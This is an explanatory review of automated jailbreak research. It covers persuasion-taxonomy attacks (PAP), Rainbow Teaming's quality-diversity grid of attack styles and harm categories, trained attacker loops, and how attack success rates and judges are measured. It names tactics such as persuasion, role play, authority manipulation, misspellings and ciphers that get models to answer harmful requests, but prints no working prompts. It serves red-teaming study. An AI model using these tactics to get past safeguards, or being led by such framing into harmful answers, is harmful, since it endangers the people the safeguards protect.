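# Jailbreak generation guided by persuasion taxonomies and attack-style archives

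## What a jailbreak tactic is and where lists of tactics come from

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a whole conversation, that gets a language model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text (the prompt) and write text in reply. Developers train them to refuse requests for help with fraud, violence or weapons. The models usually refuse when asked plainly, but less often when asked in a roundabout way. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 harmful requests to eight models, first unchanged and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11% to almost 19%. For requests about violent crime, it rose from under 2% to almost 17%.

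Jailbreaking is closely related to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other content and an AI agent reads and obeys them. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, separates the two by the attacker's goal. A jailbreaker wants output that breaks the safety rules, while an attacker using prompt injection wants to hijack the task the model was doing.

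People found many jailbreaks by trial and error, and programs now do much of the searching. Some of these programs work through a list of tactics that people wrote beforehand, such as forty persuasion techniques from social science, or a grid that crosses ten kinds of harm with ten styles of attack. Whether such a list helps the search or limits it is an open question.

### Attacker, target and judge

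The automated methods share a loop. An attacker, usually a language model, writes a prompt, and the target, which is the model under test, answers it. A judge then decides whether the answer is harmful. The judge may be a person, a check for certain words, or another language model. Some methods use the verdict only to score the attack, while others use it to choose or train the next prompt. Lin and colleagues therefore treat attacking as a search through the enormous space of possible prompts for ones that work, guided by the verdicts.

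A jailbreak tactic is how an attacker asks for something, which is separate from what the attacker asks for. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) illustrate their list of persuasion techniques with a harmless request, getting someone to quit smoking. A logical appeal cites lung cancer and the minutes of life lost to each cigarette. An emotional appeal might mention the smoker's children instead, which changes the tactic but not the request. Citing statistics to get someone to wear a seat belt would be the same logical tactic applied to a different request.

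A jailbreak tactic is whatever makes the target model more likely to answer a harmful request, such as role play, a false claim of authority or a cipher. The request itself falls into a risk category, such as fraud or self-harm. Maple and colleagues treat tactic and risk category as independent, since an attacker can use any tactic for any harm. A taxonomy is a fixed, named list of either tactics or risk categories. Many of the filters that companies put around their models rely on lists of harms. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) points out that a label for the harm is little help in spotting the steps that lead up to a harmful request, which may appear only near the end of a long conversation.

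### Red-teaming by people and by machines

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before somebody else does. The US military was using the term by the 1960s for exercises that modelled Soviet behaviour. In AI the term is now used loosely. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six published exercises and found no agreement on scope, method or what to report afterwards. The teams were made up of handpicked experts, crowds of paid or volunteer testers, or language models. The crowds had little time and tended to return to risk areas where harmful answers were easy to get, so harder areas may have gone untested.

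Automated attackers can write far more attacks than people can, but they repeat themselves even more. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) says they often either repeat known strategies or come up with new ones that fail. Two experiments on trained attackers show how this repetition develops.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a language model to attack a smaller one. In each round the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and a judge marked every attack 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training weighted each attack by A = (r − r̄)/σ, where r is its mark and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the marks in its group of 16. If one attack out of 16 succeeds, its weight is nearly +4 and each failure's is about −0.25. The update makes the wording of the successful attack more probable and the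 wording of the failed ones less probable. No term in the formula rewards an attack for differing from the others. After 24 updates, across three runs, first-try success on requests held out of training had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points, but attacks on the same request kept only 61 to 63% of their original spread.

In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the point in the loop where attacks begin to narrow. They narrowed even when Tava froze the target so that it could not learn to refuse. This happened sooner than with the learning target, but by the end both versions had lost about half their spread. Attacks that resembled an earlier successful one succeeded 10 to 15 points more often than the rest, and this small advantage seems to have been enough to cause the narrowing. In the last rounds of both versions, more than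 80% of the attacks began with the same four words, although other openings still succeeded about half the time.

Tava ran each condition once, with one judge, and part of the measured narrowing came from attacks getting longer. Neither experiment changed the reward, which would be the direct test. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) comes closer to that test, though with a different attacker. A training term that favoured diverse attacks slightly lowered success on familiar tasks and raised it on unfamiliar ones. But with some settings, the same term made training collapse, and the researchers could not explain why.

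A designer can also force variety by telling the attacker which tactic from a list to use next, instead of rewarding it for being different. Tava deliberately kept descriptions of strategies out of the attacker's instructions, so those runs give a fair picture of what an attacker does without a list.

### What an attack success rate counts

Most of the evidence about attackers comes as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, prompts or requests that succeed. The rate depends heavily on which of these is counted. Zeng and colleagues report that their attack broke over 92% of requests within ten trials on three models. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) also reports over 90%, but this is the share of prompts that work in a finished grid, after 2,000 rounds in which better prompts replaced worse ones. The two figures therefore can't be used to rank the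 methods.

The number of tries matters as much. If each try independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that 40 tries all fail is 0.98^40, or about 0.45, so the chance of at least one success is about 55%. In general, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance that each try succeeds. A table can therefore list the same attack on the same target as 2% or 55% successful, depending on whether it counts single tries or sets of 40.

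Real requests vary in difficulty, which changes this arithmetic. If each try succeeds 4% of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half, the average success rate per try is still 2%, but 40 tries break only about 40% of requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore lets the chance of success vary from one request to the next. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter count, in which a request is broken only if every try succeeds. Over ten tries, an attack that works half the time would score 99.9% if one success is enough and 0.1% if all ten tries must succeed.

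Published success rates for jailbreaks are not always comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a comparison in which a new method scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new method's score came from picking among 392 answers per request, and the established method's from a single answer. The paper also reports a test that sent 160 requests from another large comparison to Llama 2, an older model from Meta, with no jailbreak. Each request was sent 50 times at a setting that makes answers more random, and at least one answer was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had scored 88%, under a slightly different judge. Some of the requests were barely harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), which raises scores with or without a jailbreak.

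The measured success rate also depends on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unaltered requests gave a success rate of 100% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model assessed the answers. Even a decent judge can greatly overstate the success rate when true successes are rare. One that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones will report a rate of 14% when the true rate is 5%, and most of the answers it flags will be harmless. Changing the judge can also reverse how models rank. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude Haiku looked safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under one judge (24% against 40%) and much less safe under another (64% against 36%).

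Maple and colleagues publish their judge's error rates, which too few papers do. Checked against human labels, the judge marked 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and 37.9% of safe answers as harmful. The 37.9% rate cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least that share of all answers, and it flagged under 19%. The human-labelled answers were presumably harder to judge than most. Either way, a gap of a few percentage points between two attacks is weak evidence that one works better.

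### Where the lists come from

Some lists come from existing scholarship. Zeng and colleagues took theirs from research on persuasion in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. An advantage is that researchers developed these categories over decades and for other purposes, so the list does not simply reflect what jailbreakers are doing now. But it describes how people persuade other people, so it omits tactics that don't rely on persuasion, such as writing a request in cipher.

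Other lists are based on the judgement of the researchers who built the attacker. *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attacker that works over several turns, has 28 predefined categories and labels each successful prompt by keyword. The words "academic" and "study" count towards both "educational framing" and "research context", so one prompt can easily get both labels. Rainbow Teaming, which fills a grid with one prompt for each pairing of attack style and harm, also uses attack styles fixed in advance.

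The remaining source is records of real attacks. Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack an Italian language model, collected 1,364 conversations, and used them to refine a list assembled from earlier taxonomies. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws on more experienced attackers. Its 28 jailbreaks come from a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to report ways round its safeguards, from red-teamers at the British and American government AI safety institutes, and from published papers. Nineteen of the 28 use ciphers. Records show tactics that somebody has tried, but they reflect who was attacking, which model, and for how long.

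In practice, lists draw on a mix of sources, and whoever compiles one also decides how finely to divide the tactics. Giarrusso and colleagues condensed the forty persuasion techniques of Zeng and colleagues into six categories, with some additions from elsewhere. An attacker that succeeds once in each of the six categories has full coverage of persuasion by the shorter list, but may have used only six of the forty techniques.

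### What a list could limit

The most obvious concern about a list of tactics is that it may be incomplete. If the list doesn't include ciphers, an attacker that uses only listed tactics will not write in cipher.

Attacks generated from a list could also be too similar within each tactic. "Logical appeal" covers cancer statistics, the yearly cost of cigarettes and a dozen other arguments for quitting smoking, but an attacker told to make a logical appeal may use the cancer statistics every time. In one of Tava's runs, the mix of tactics became more even during training, while attacks that shared a tactic and a request became markedly more similar in meaning.

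A list of tactics could also limit combinations. Forty techniques make 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, and an attacker that applies one technique at a time won't deliberately try any of them. Whether a list records combinations depends on how it classifies attacks. Maple and colleagues file every attack under its single dominant mechanism, which makes attacks easier to count but leaves out the other mechanisms they use. Giarrusso and colleagues label all the techniques in a conversation because their students often combined them, and several of the jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* also combine techniques. Adding entries to a list helps with missing tactics, but it doesn't reduce repetitive wording, and it increases the number of untried combinations.

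Some see borrowed lists as a strength because they keep an attacker trying tactics that a search for success alone would abandon. Others see them as a limit, because an attacker cannot find tactics that nobody wrote down, and think it would do better to build a strategy library, a store of tactics drawn from its own attempts. A third view is that the list matters rather little, and that the real limit is how well the attacker adapts its prompts to the target's answers.

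## Persuasive adversarial prompts and the case for borrowing from social science

Zeng and colleagues built the best-known attacker that uses a list of persuasion techniques borrowed from social science. A language model rewrites a harmful request to apply one technique from the list, and the attacker sends the result to the target. Zeng and colleagues call the rewritten request a persuasive adversarial prompt (PAP).

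### Why persuasion might work on a model

Models learn from text that people wrote, much of it meant to persuade, so they may respond to persuasion much as people do. If they do, researchers can use the techniques that social scientists have been naming and sorting for decades instead of discovering them by trial and error. Giarrusso and colleagues make the same argument about training text and add that models also absorb patterns of negotiation from human dialogue.

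Zeng and colleagues began with little evidence that persuasion works on language models. They cite a Reddit user who got bomb-making instructions from a chatbot with an emotional appeal, and they note that the word "persuasion" appears over 1.5 million times in C4, a large collection of web text that developers often use for training. The word count only shows that people write about persuasion, so the argument that it works on models depends on the experiments.

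Zeng and colleagues observed that few earlier jailbreaks treated the model as a partner in conversation. Some treated it as an algorithm, for instance by adding a string of nonsense characters that a program had calculated. Others treated it as an instruction follower and told it to play a character or continue a story. The researchers also criticized the role-play prompts in circulation, which people wrote by hand and reused as fixed templates. Such templates take a lot of work to write and are easy to block, whereas a catalogue of techniques can yield a differently worded prompt for every request.

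Role play and invented scenes are therefore missing from the list by design, since Zeng and colleagues wanted to study persuasion separately from them.

### Forty techniques

The taxonomy has 40 techniques, which Zeng and colleagues say fall under 13 broader strategies, although their table names 15. For example, information-based persuasion covers logical appeal and evidence-based persuasion, and credibility-based persuasion covers endorsements from experts, authorities and ordinary people. Other strategies work through social norms, relationships, emotions or scarcity.

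Thirty-one techniques count as ethical and nine as unethical, depending on whether they harm the person being persuaded. The unethical ones include threats, false promises, rumours and misrepresentation. This distinction means less when the audience is a model and the request is harmful. The rewriting model could invent data or an authority if a technique called for it, so an "ethical" appeal to evidence may cite a study that doesn't exist.

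An appendix links each technique to the social science behind it. It cites 20 works, but 29 of the 40 techniques draw on at least one of three general ones: a textbook on persuasion, a review article on compliance and conformity, and a handbook chapter on interpersonal influence. The list of techniques is therefore a fair summary of the textbook view of persuasion, based on decades of research mostly as reported in a few surveys.

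### From a technique to a prompt

Zeng and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to do the rewriting, and gave it a technique's name, its definition and an example about quitting smoking. The results were unreliable because GPT-4's safety training interfered. For example, when they asked it to rewrite a question about self-harm, it produced a question about coping with difficult feelings. So they trained their own rewriting model, which they call a persuasive paraphraser.

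The researchers collected between 100 and 230 examples, depending on the study. Each example had a plain request, the name of a technique, and a version of the request that applied it. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on these examples, giving the already trained model extra training on this narrow task. The resulting paraphraser needed only a new request and the name of a technique.

The target model answers the rewritten request, and a GPT-4 judge scores the answer from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful). Only a 5 counts as a jailbreak. In earlier work, this judge's scores matched those of human annotators fairly well (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

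The judge compares the answer with the original request. A rewritten request may drift into something milder, and an answer to the milder question is of little use to an attacker. For a different attack, *SoK* (2025), a comparison of attacks, defences and judges, found that success rates for the same saved answers differed by 71 to 87 percentage points depending on whether the judge was given the original request or the rewritten one.

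### Every technique against every kind of harm

In their first study, which they call a broad scan, Zeng and colleagues tried all 40 techniques on each of the 14 risk categories in OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 wrote three requests for each category, and the paraphraser produced 20 versions of each request with each technique. The researchers sent all 33,600 prompts (14 × 3 × 40 × 20) to GPT-3.5.

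This paraphraser was trained on 120 examples, three for each technique, all rewrites of the same request. It still worked on other topics. Zeng and colleagues checked 240 of its prompts by hand and found that 92.9% applied the intended technique, with a margin of error of about three points. Fewer than 10% overlapped with other tactics such as fictional framing.

GPT-3.5 refused all 42 requests in their plain form. After the paraphraser rewrote them, the model gave some harmful answers in every risk category. Fraud and illegal activity were the easiest categories to break, while hate, harassment and violence were harder. Zeng and colleagues suggest that existing guidelines define hate and violence more clearly, so developers can train against them more easily. That explanation is plausible, but the scan doesn't test it.

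Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the strongest techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories. Threats did poorly.

The best technique also depended on the type of harm. Logical appeal worked very well for requests to practise law without a licence and less well for political campaigning, while the reverse was true of appeals to negative emotion. This is probably the paper's best argument for working through a list of techniques. A search that optimises for success could easily settle on logical appeal because it had the highest average, and would then do worse than necessary on political campaigning.

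The individual results are less reliable than the total of 33,600 prompts might suggest. Each pairing of a technique with a risk category has 60 prompts, but these are 20 versions each of only three requests. One easy request can raise a pairing's success rate to 33% on its own, which is above the 30% threshold for highlighting in Zeng and colleagues' chart. The ranking of techniques also depends on how well the paraphraser writes each one. Threats may have failed because threatening a model doesn't work, or because three examples weren't enough to teach the paraphraser to write threats well.

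### Fifty requests and five models

The second study was closer to what a determined attacker might do. Zeng and colleagues took 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and trained a new paraphraser on 230 prompts that had succeeded in the broad scan. Part of this attacker's strength may therefore come from training on examples that had already worked against GPT-3.5, rather than from the list of persuasion techniques.

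The attacker tried one technique after another, each in a fresh conversation, and stopped at the first answer that the judge scored 5. Within three trials, it succeeded on 68% of the requests with Llama 2 (the smallest version, 7 billion parameters), 86% with GPT-3.5 and 88% with GPT-4, but on none with Claude 1 or Claude 2. Within ten trials, the success rate rose to 92% for Llama 2, 94% for GPT-3.5 and 92% for GPT-4.

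A "trial" here is a full pass through all 40 techniques, so three trials allow up to 120 prompts per request and ten allow up to 400. If every prompt had the same independent chance of success, about 0.6% would be enough to succeed on 92% of requests within 400 prompts. A patient attacker could script that many attempts, so the result matters for security, but it doesn't mean that a persuasive message usually worked.

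By the same arithmetic, a judge that wrongly gave a 5 to 0.6% of answers could produce a rate of 92% with no real jailbreaks. Such mistakes are unlikely to be the full explanation, because the judge gave no 5s to the 6,000 answers from each Claude model, collected over three trials on 50 requests. But those answers were presumably refusals, and a judge is more likely to make a mistake on an answer that partly complies.

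For comparison, Zeng and colleagues ran PAIR, in which an attacking model revises its prompt after seeing the target's answer, with the same budget of 120 prompts per request. PAIR succeeded on 30% of requests on Llama 2, 42% on GPT-3.5 and 54% on GPT-4, so a fixed list did better than an adaptive attacker on these models. However, PAIR's attacking model was not fine-tuned on successful jailbreaks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation.

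Zeng and colleagues also suggest that more capable models may be easier to persuade, because GPT-4 complied after fewer trials than GPT-3.5, but the differences are far too small to support a trend. After three trials, the attacks had succeeded on 88% of requests for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-3.5, a difference of one request out of 50. After ten trials, GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable, also by one request.

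All five target models date from 2023, so the rates measured on them are very weak evidence of how often persuasion works on the models people use now.

### The failure on Claude

On both Claude models, three passes through the 40 techniques failed on all 50 requests, and success was still low after ten. Other attacks also did badly, though PAIR had a 4% success rate on each model. Zeng and colleagues think this may be because Anthropic had trained Claude partly on feedback from another AI model. That explanation is hard to check. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark that compared 18 attacks on 33 models, points out that Anthropic's service included filters that outside researchers could not switch off. The apparent resistance to persuasion may therefore have come from a filter catching the prompt or the answer.

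The Claude models did have weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work in which elaborate fictional scenarios had worked, and they tested 77 such templates from a jailbreak website on Claude themselves. This is the clearest sign in their paper that the list of forty techniques could limit what testers find. Someone who tested these models with only those techniques would have found little wrong, while people online were sharing prompts of a kind that the list leaves out.

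### Re-tests with other judges

Zeng and colleagues told Meta and OpenAI about the attack before publishing, and withheld the paraphraser to make misuse harder. This was a reasonable precaution, but as a result most later tests of PAP used a substitute paraphraser.

*HarmBench* prompted an ordinary model to do the rewriting, choosing Mixtral, an open model, over OpenAI's models to save money. It also used only the five techniques that had done best in the broad scan. Averaged over all the models tested, 16.6% of these prompts succeeded, compared with about 25% of plain requests, so persuasion apparently lowered the success rate.

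In the table, the first two columns of figures are from Zeng and colleagues and give the share of requests broken. The last two are from *HarmBench* and give the share of single prompts that worked across its 200 standard requests, which resemble those in AdvBench. Both tested the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Target | Requests broken, up to 120 prompts | Requests broken, up to 400 prompts | Single persuasive prompts that worked | Plain requests that worked |
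|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68% | 92% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 94% | 10.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% | 10.8% | 10.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | low | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The two studies' figures for Llama 2 may describe much the same thing, even though they seem to conflict. If each prompt independently had a 0.7% chance of success, trying 120 prompts per request would succeed at least once for 57% of requests, and trying 400 would succeed for 94%. Zeng and colleagues measured 68% and 92%. The match is partly luck, because requests differ in difficulty and the two studies used different rewriters and judges.

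With GPT-4, however, a 10.8% success rate per prompt means that 120 prompts should break almost every request, yet 12% of requests were never broken. Some requests are probably much harder than others, and repeating the forty techniques rarely works on them.

Persuasive requests most likely did worse than plain ones because the rewriting slightly changed what was being requested, a problem Zeng and colleagues also had when they prompted GPT-4. Zephyr, a small open model that its developers had not trained to refuse, complied with 83% of the plain standard requests but only 31% of the persuasive ones. It hardly needed persuading, so the rewriting itself must have lowered compliance. The 16.6% average therefore reflects poor rewriting as well as resistance to persuasion, and it probably understates how well the original attack works.

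A second re-test came out very differently. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared 37 jailbreaks on 313 requests and scored how useful the answers were. They had tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and found that the full answers contained nothing useful for making a bomb. Their judge gives a refusal 0 and any other answer the average of its ratings for how specific and how convincing it is, on a scale from 0 to 1.

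Under this judge, PAP and PAIR were the strongest attacks. *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024) reports that four methods, at least three of them PAP techniques, averaged between 0.39 and 0.74 on GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. No other method averaged more than 0.37. The top four scored between 0.52 and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 70B, so Meta's newer and larger model was no safer from them.

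The choice of judge is unlikely to explain why PAP came near the bottom of one ranking and near the top of the other. Souly and colleagues checked both judges against human labels, and both ranked jailbreaks much as people did. A better explanation is how the target models responded to the requests before any rewriting. Souly and colleagues kept only requests that leading models refused, and their three targets all refused them by default, so persuasion could only increase compliance. Many of the open models in *HarmBench* would answer a plain request, in which case persuasion could not help and a clumsy rewrite could make the answer worse. The results from Souly and colleagues are therefore more informative about whether persuasion can move a model from refusing to answering.

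The GPT-4 judge that Zeng and colleagues used scored answers 0.21 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, when compared with human labels on 1,361 answers. Its ranking of jailbreaks also barely resembled the human one. Zeng and colleagues were partly protected from these errors because they counted only the top score as a success, whereas this comparison used the whole scale. Even so, some of their successes were probably answers that sounded harmful but weren't much help.

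Persuasive prompts may also do less damage to the quality of the model's answers, which refusal rates don't measure. Souly and colleagues found that the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to make the model's answers worse. On a standard test of general knowledge, GPT-4o normally got 75% right, but every attack that used Base64 (a way of writing text as a string of letters and digits) brought it below 15%. A persuasive message is in ordinary language, so the model doesn't have to decode it.

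If an attacker could use the best jailbreak for each request, the average score on GPT-4o would rise from 0.74 for the best single method to 0.95. Some of that gain comes from having more attempts. But it is also consistent with the broad scan of GPT-3.5, where the tactic with the best average wasn't the best one for every request.

### How later work uses the list

Researchers still use PAP in 2025 and 2026, though seldom with all of its persuasion techniques. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), which builds safety benchmarks from existing attacks, applies the five most effective techniques to 200 *HarmBench* requests, making 1,000 prompts. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) uses only logical appeal, on the grounds that it had the highest success rate in the original paper. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which studies how to build good behaviour into a model from the start of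 training, uses a set of 50 persuasive rewrites of AdvBench requests as one of several safety tests.

*The Trojan Knowledge* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on better-protected models. It tested five PAP techniques on the *HarmBench* and StrongREJECT requests, and all five performed poorly against models with strong guardrails. The paper proposes a rival attack, so its researchers had little reason to make PAP perform well. But the finding is believable, because developers have had the taxonomy since January 2024 and good reason to train against it.

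None of these studies tests all forty techniques on a newer model. They test either one technique or five that were chosen for their average performance on a single 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The broad scan itself gives reason to distrust this shortcut, since a technique with a middling average could still be the best one for a particular kind of harm. A newer model also may not have the same weak spots as GPT-3.5. If developers have trained hardest against the famous techniques, the obscure ones near the bottom of the old ranking may now work better. Testing all forty on a current model would take few resources and would show whether the breadth of the list is still useful.

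### One message, one technique

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the main limit of their method is that every attack is a single message applying a single technique. People mix techniques and persuade over the course of a conversation. Some techniques on the list hardly make sense outside a conversation. "Foot in the door" means starting with a small request to prepare for a larger one, and "reciprocity", as the taxonomy defines it, means adapting to the other party's way of speaking. A single message can refer to such techniques but can't really carry them out, so low scores for them in the broad scan would be weak evidence of how well they work in conversation.

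Conversation may or may not help the attacker. Zeng and colleagues cite an experiment in which several turns of persuasion worked better than one at getting models to accept misinformation, but they also suggest that a model may be more likely to refuse again when its earlier refusal is visible in the conversation. Their own attacker avoided this problem by starting a new conversation after every failure, so it couldn't use the target's refusals to improve its next attempt.

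The scan also used the same number of prompts for every technique. Real users prefer some techniques, such as emotional appeals, so the results don't show which kinds of persuasion a deployed model is most likely to encounter. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether people would give in to the same prompts. Without that comparison, it's hard to say how far models respond to persuasion as people do, which was the reason for borrowing from social science.

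*PsychJail* (2026) criticizes PAP for turning the taxonomy into static templates. It instead trains an attacker to choose tactics from a social-science list and order them over several turns of conversation. This approach also draws on the study of persuasion. When people notice that somebody is trying to persuade them, they reinterpret what that person is saying. A persuader has to respond to that change, which a prompt written in advance can't do.

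## Rainbow Teaming and the case for filling a grid

Zeng and colleagues gave every persuasion technique the same number of prompts, but their attacker wrote each prompt from scratch, so success with one technique didn't help with the next. Samvelyan and colleagues' method, Rainbow Teaming, also works through a list, but it makes new attacks out of old ones. It pairs each of ten tactics, which the researchers call attack styles, with each of ten risk categories, and keeps the best prompt so far for each of the 100 combinations.

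Filling a grid like this makes the search try every combination, including tactics that an attacker looking only for success would drop after a few failures. An attack that works in one part of the grid can also be the starting point for an attack elsewhere. Samvelyan and colleagues give the example of a prompt about planning a crime, which may need only small changes to work for hacking.

### Searching for many good solutions

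Most search algorithms look for the single best solution to a problem. Quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions that differ in ways the user has chosen. It needs two functions. The fitness f(x) is a number for how good a solution x is, and the descriptor d(x) lists the features of x, such as "fraud, role play". For every possible combination of features z, the search tries to find

x*(z) = the x with the highest f(x) among all x for which d(x) = z.

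An ordinary search would return only the x with the highest f(x) overall, whatever its features.

Rainbow Teaming adapts a quality-diversity algorithm called MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain it with the example of an engineer who wants the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. The algorithm keeps a grid, called the archive, with one cell for each combination. Each cell stores the fastest robot found so far for that combination, called the elite. The algorithm starts with some random designs. Then it repeatedly picks a random elite, makes a random change to its design, and measures the new robot's speed, height and weight. The new robot goes into the cell for its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot.

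Clune's earlier work with other colleagues had shown why a grid might help. Their simulated soft robots rarely used a stiff, bone-like material, even after the researchers tried many different settings. The researchers could have rewarded the use of bone, but they didn't know how much to ask for. If the amount of bone is one axis of a grid, the algorithm finds the best robot at every level. A jailbreak attacker that stops trying historical scenarios, for example, after some early failures has much the same problem, and a grid addresses it in the same way.

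Mouret and Clune also tested whether solutions in one cell help the search in others. They evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina", with 20 runs for each method. MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than random sampling, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm or an earlier quality-diversity method. It also found better networks overall than the ordinary algorithm, even though that algorithm optimised only for performance. Most elites had parents in nearby cells, but when the researchers traced four elites back through all their ancestors, the lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid. A search confined to one region might never have found those elites. The paper was a preliminary draft whose experiments the two researchers planned to redo, and its toy task is very different from jailbreaking a chatbot, so whether jailbreaks in one cell help find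 others elsewhere needs a separate test.

### Rainbow Teaming's loop

The ten attack styles are slang, technical terms, role play, authority manipulation, misspellings, word play, emotional manipulation, hypotheticals, historical scenarios and uncommon dialects. Two of them, authority and emotion, overlap with the persuasion techniques of Zeng and colleagues. Ciphers are missing from this list too. The risk categories extend a list that Meta wrote for Llama Guard, its model for classifying unsafe text.

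In each round, the program randomly picks a parent prompt from the archive and a target cell. Every prompt is equally likely to be picked, but weak cells are more likely than strong ones. Suppose the parent is a role-play prompt about planning a crime, and the target cell is fraud with misspellings. A language model called the mutator (here Llama 2 70B) rewrites the parent to be about fraud, then rewrites the result with misspellings. The researchers wrote examples of each style for the mutator to imitate.

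A filter then discards any new prompt whose wording is too similar to its parent's. It measures similarity with BLEU, a machine translation metric based on shared words and phrases. The filter removes about 24% of the rewrites, and the rest go to the target.

The judge, also Llama 2 70B, compares the target's answer to the new prompt with its answer to the cell's current prompt and decides which is more harmful. It repeats the comparison several times, with the answers in both orders, because language models can favour an answer based on its position. If the new answer wins the majority of these comparisons, the new prompt replaces the current one in the cell.

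Samvelyan and colleagues also tried a simpler method that scores each answer separately, using Llama Guard's estimate of the probability that the answer was unsafe. The resulting prompts did better than the standard version's when Llama Guard assessed them and worse when GPT-4 did, so the search had probably found answers that Llama Guard rates as more unsafe than they are. The search also made few further changes once the scores reached their maximum, because no new prompt could beat them, whereas a pairwise judge can still pick the more harmful of two unsafe answers.

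### A small grid with numbers

The program still uses Llama Guard's probability as fitness, but only to decide which cell to work on next. For example, a grid might have one risk category, fraud, and two styles, role-play and slang. If the role-play prompt has a fitness of 0.9 and the slang prompt 0.1, the search should spend most of its time on slang.

The pseudocode in the paper gives the chance of choosing cell z as

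p(z) ∝ exp(F[z]/t),

where F[z] is the fitness of the prompt now in the cell and t, the temperature, sets how strong the preference is (a lower temperature makes it stronger). A comment beside the formula describes it as a bias towards low fitness, and the main text agrees. But the formula does the opposite. With t = 0.5, it would choose role play about 83% of the time and slang only 17%.

Adding a minus sign fixes the formula. With p(z) ∝ exp(−F[z]/t), the weights are exp(−1.8) ≈ 0.165 for role play and exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.819 for slang, so the program chooses role play about 17% of the time and slang about 83%. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024), a follow-up, prints exp((1 − F)/t) instead. This gives the same probabilities, because the extra factor exp(1/t) is the same for every cell and cancels out. The original formula is therefore almost certainly a misprint.

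Suppose the program now chooses slang and takes the role-play prompt as the parent. The mutator rewrites it in slang, the judge picks the new answer, and the fitness of the slang cell rises from 0.1 to 0.7. In the next round, the chance of choosing slang falls to about 60%, so the program is more likely to choose role play than before, even though role play is still the stronger cell.

The real experiments used t = 0.1, which makes the preference for weak cells far stronger. In a grid of 100 cells where 99 have a fitness of 0.9 and one has a fitness of 0.1, the weak cell would get about 97% of the attempts. An attacker that Tava trained on its own successes would do roughly the reverse. However, the search may waste a lot of effort on hopeless cells. Mouret and Clune warn that some cells may be impossible to fill, such as one for a robot whose height and weight are physically incompatible.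 Similarly, the program would keep looking for a misspelled prompt that gets a given model to help with terrorism, even if none exists.

### Labels chosen in advance

MAP-Elites generates a solution, then measures it to determine which cell it belongs in. Rainbow Teaming instead chooses the cell first, has the mutator write a prompt for it, and files the result there without checking that it fits. Samvelyan and colleagues had good reasons for this. A classifier would mislabel some prompts, and a mutator without a target cell could miss whole categories. Choosing the cell in advance also lets the search avoid areas where it already has strong attacks.

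Rainbow Teaming's archive files each prompt under the attack style the program requested, which may not be the style the mutator used. If the program requests slang but the mutator writes a story inside a story, and the prompt works, it still goes into the slang cell. Rainbow Teaming can therefore find a tactic that isn't on its borrowed list, but the find is hard to notice because someone would have to read the prompts to see that slang had little to do with the success.

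The rewriting can also mix tactics. When the mutator rewrites a role-play prompt with misspellings, the new prompt may well keep the role play but be filed under misspellings. Rainbow Teaming can therefore reach combinations that an attacker starting from scratch with one technique would be unlikely to try. But the grid doesn't show which combinations it reached, so a row of successes for misspellings is weak evidence that the misspellings caused them.

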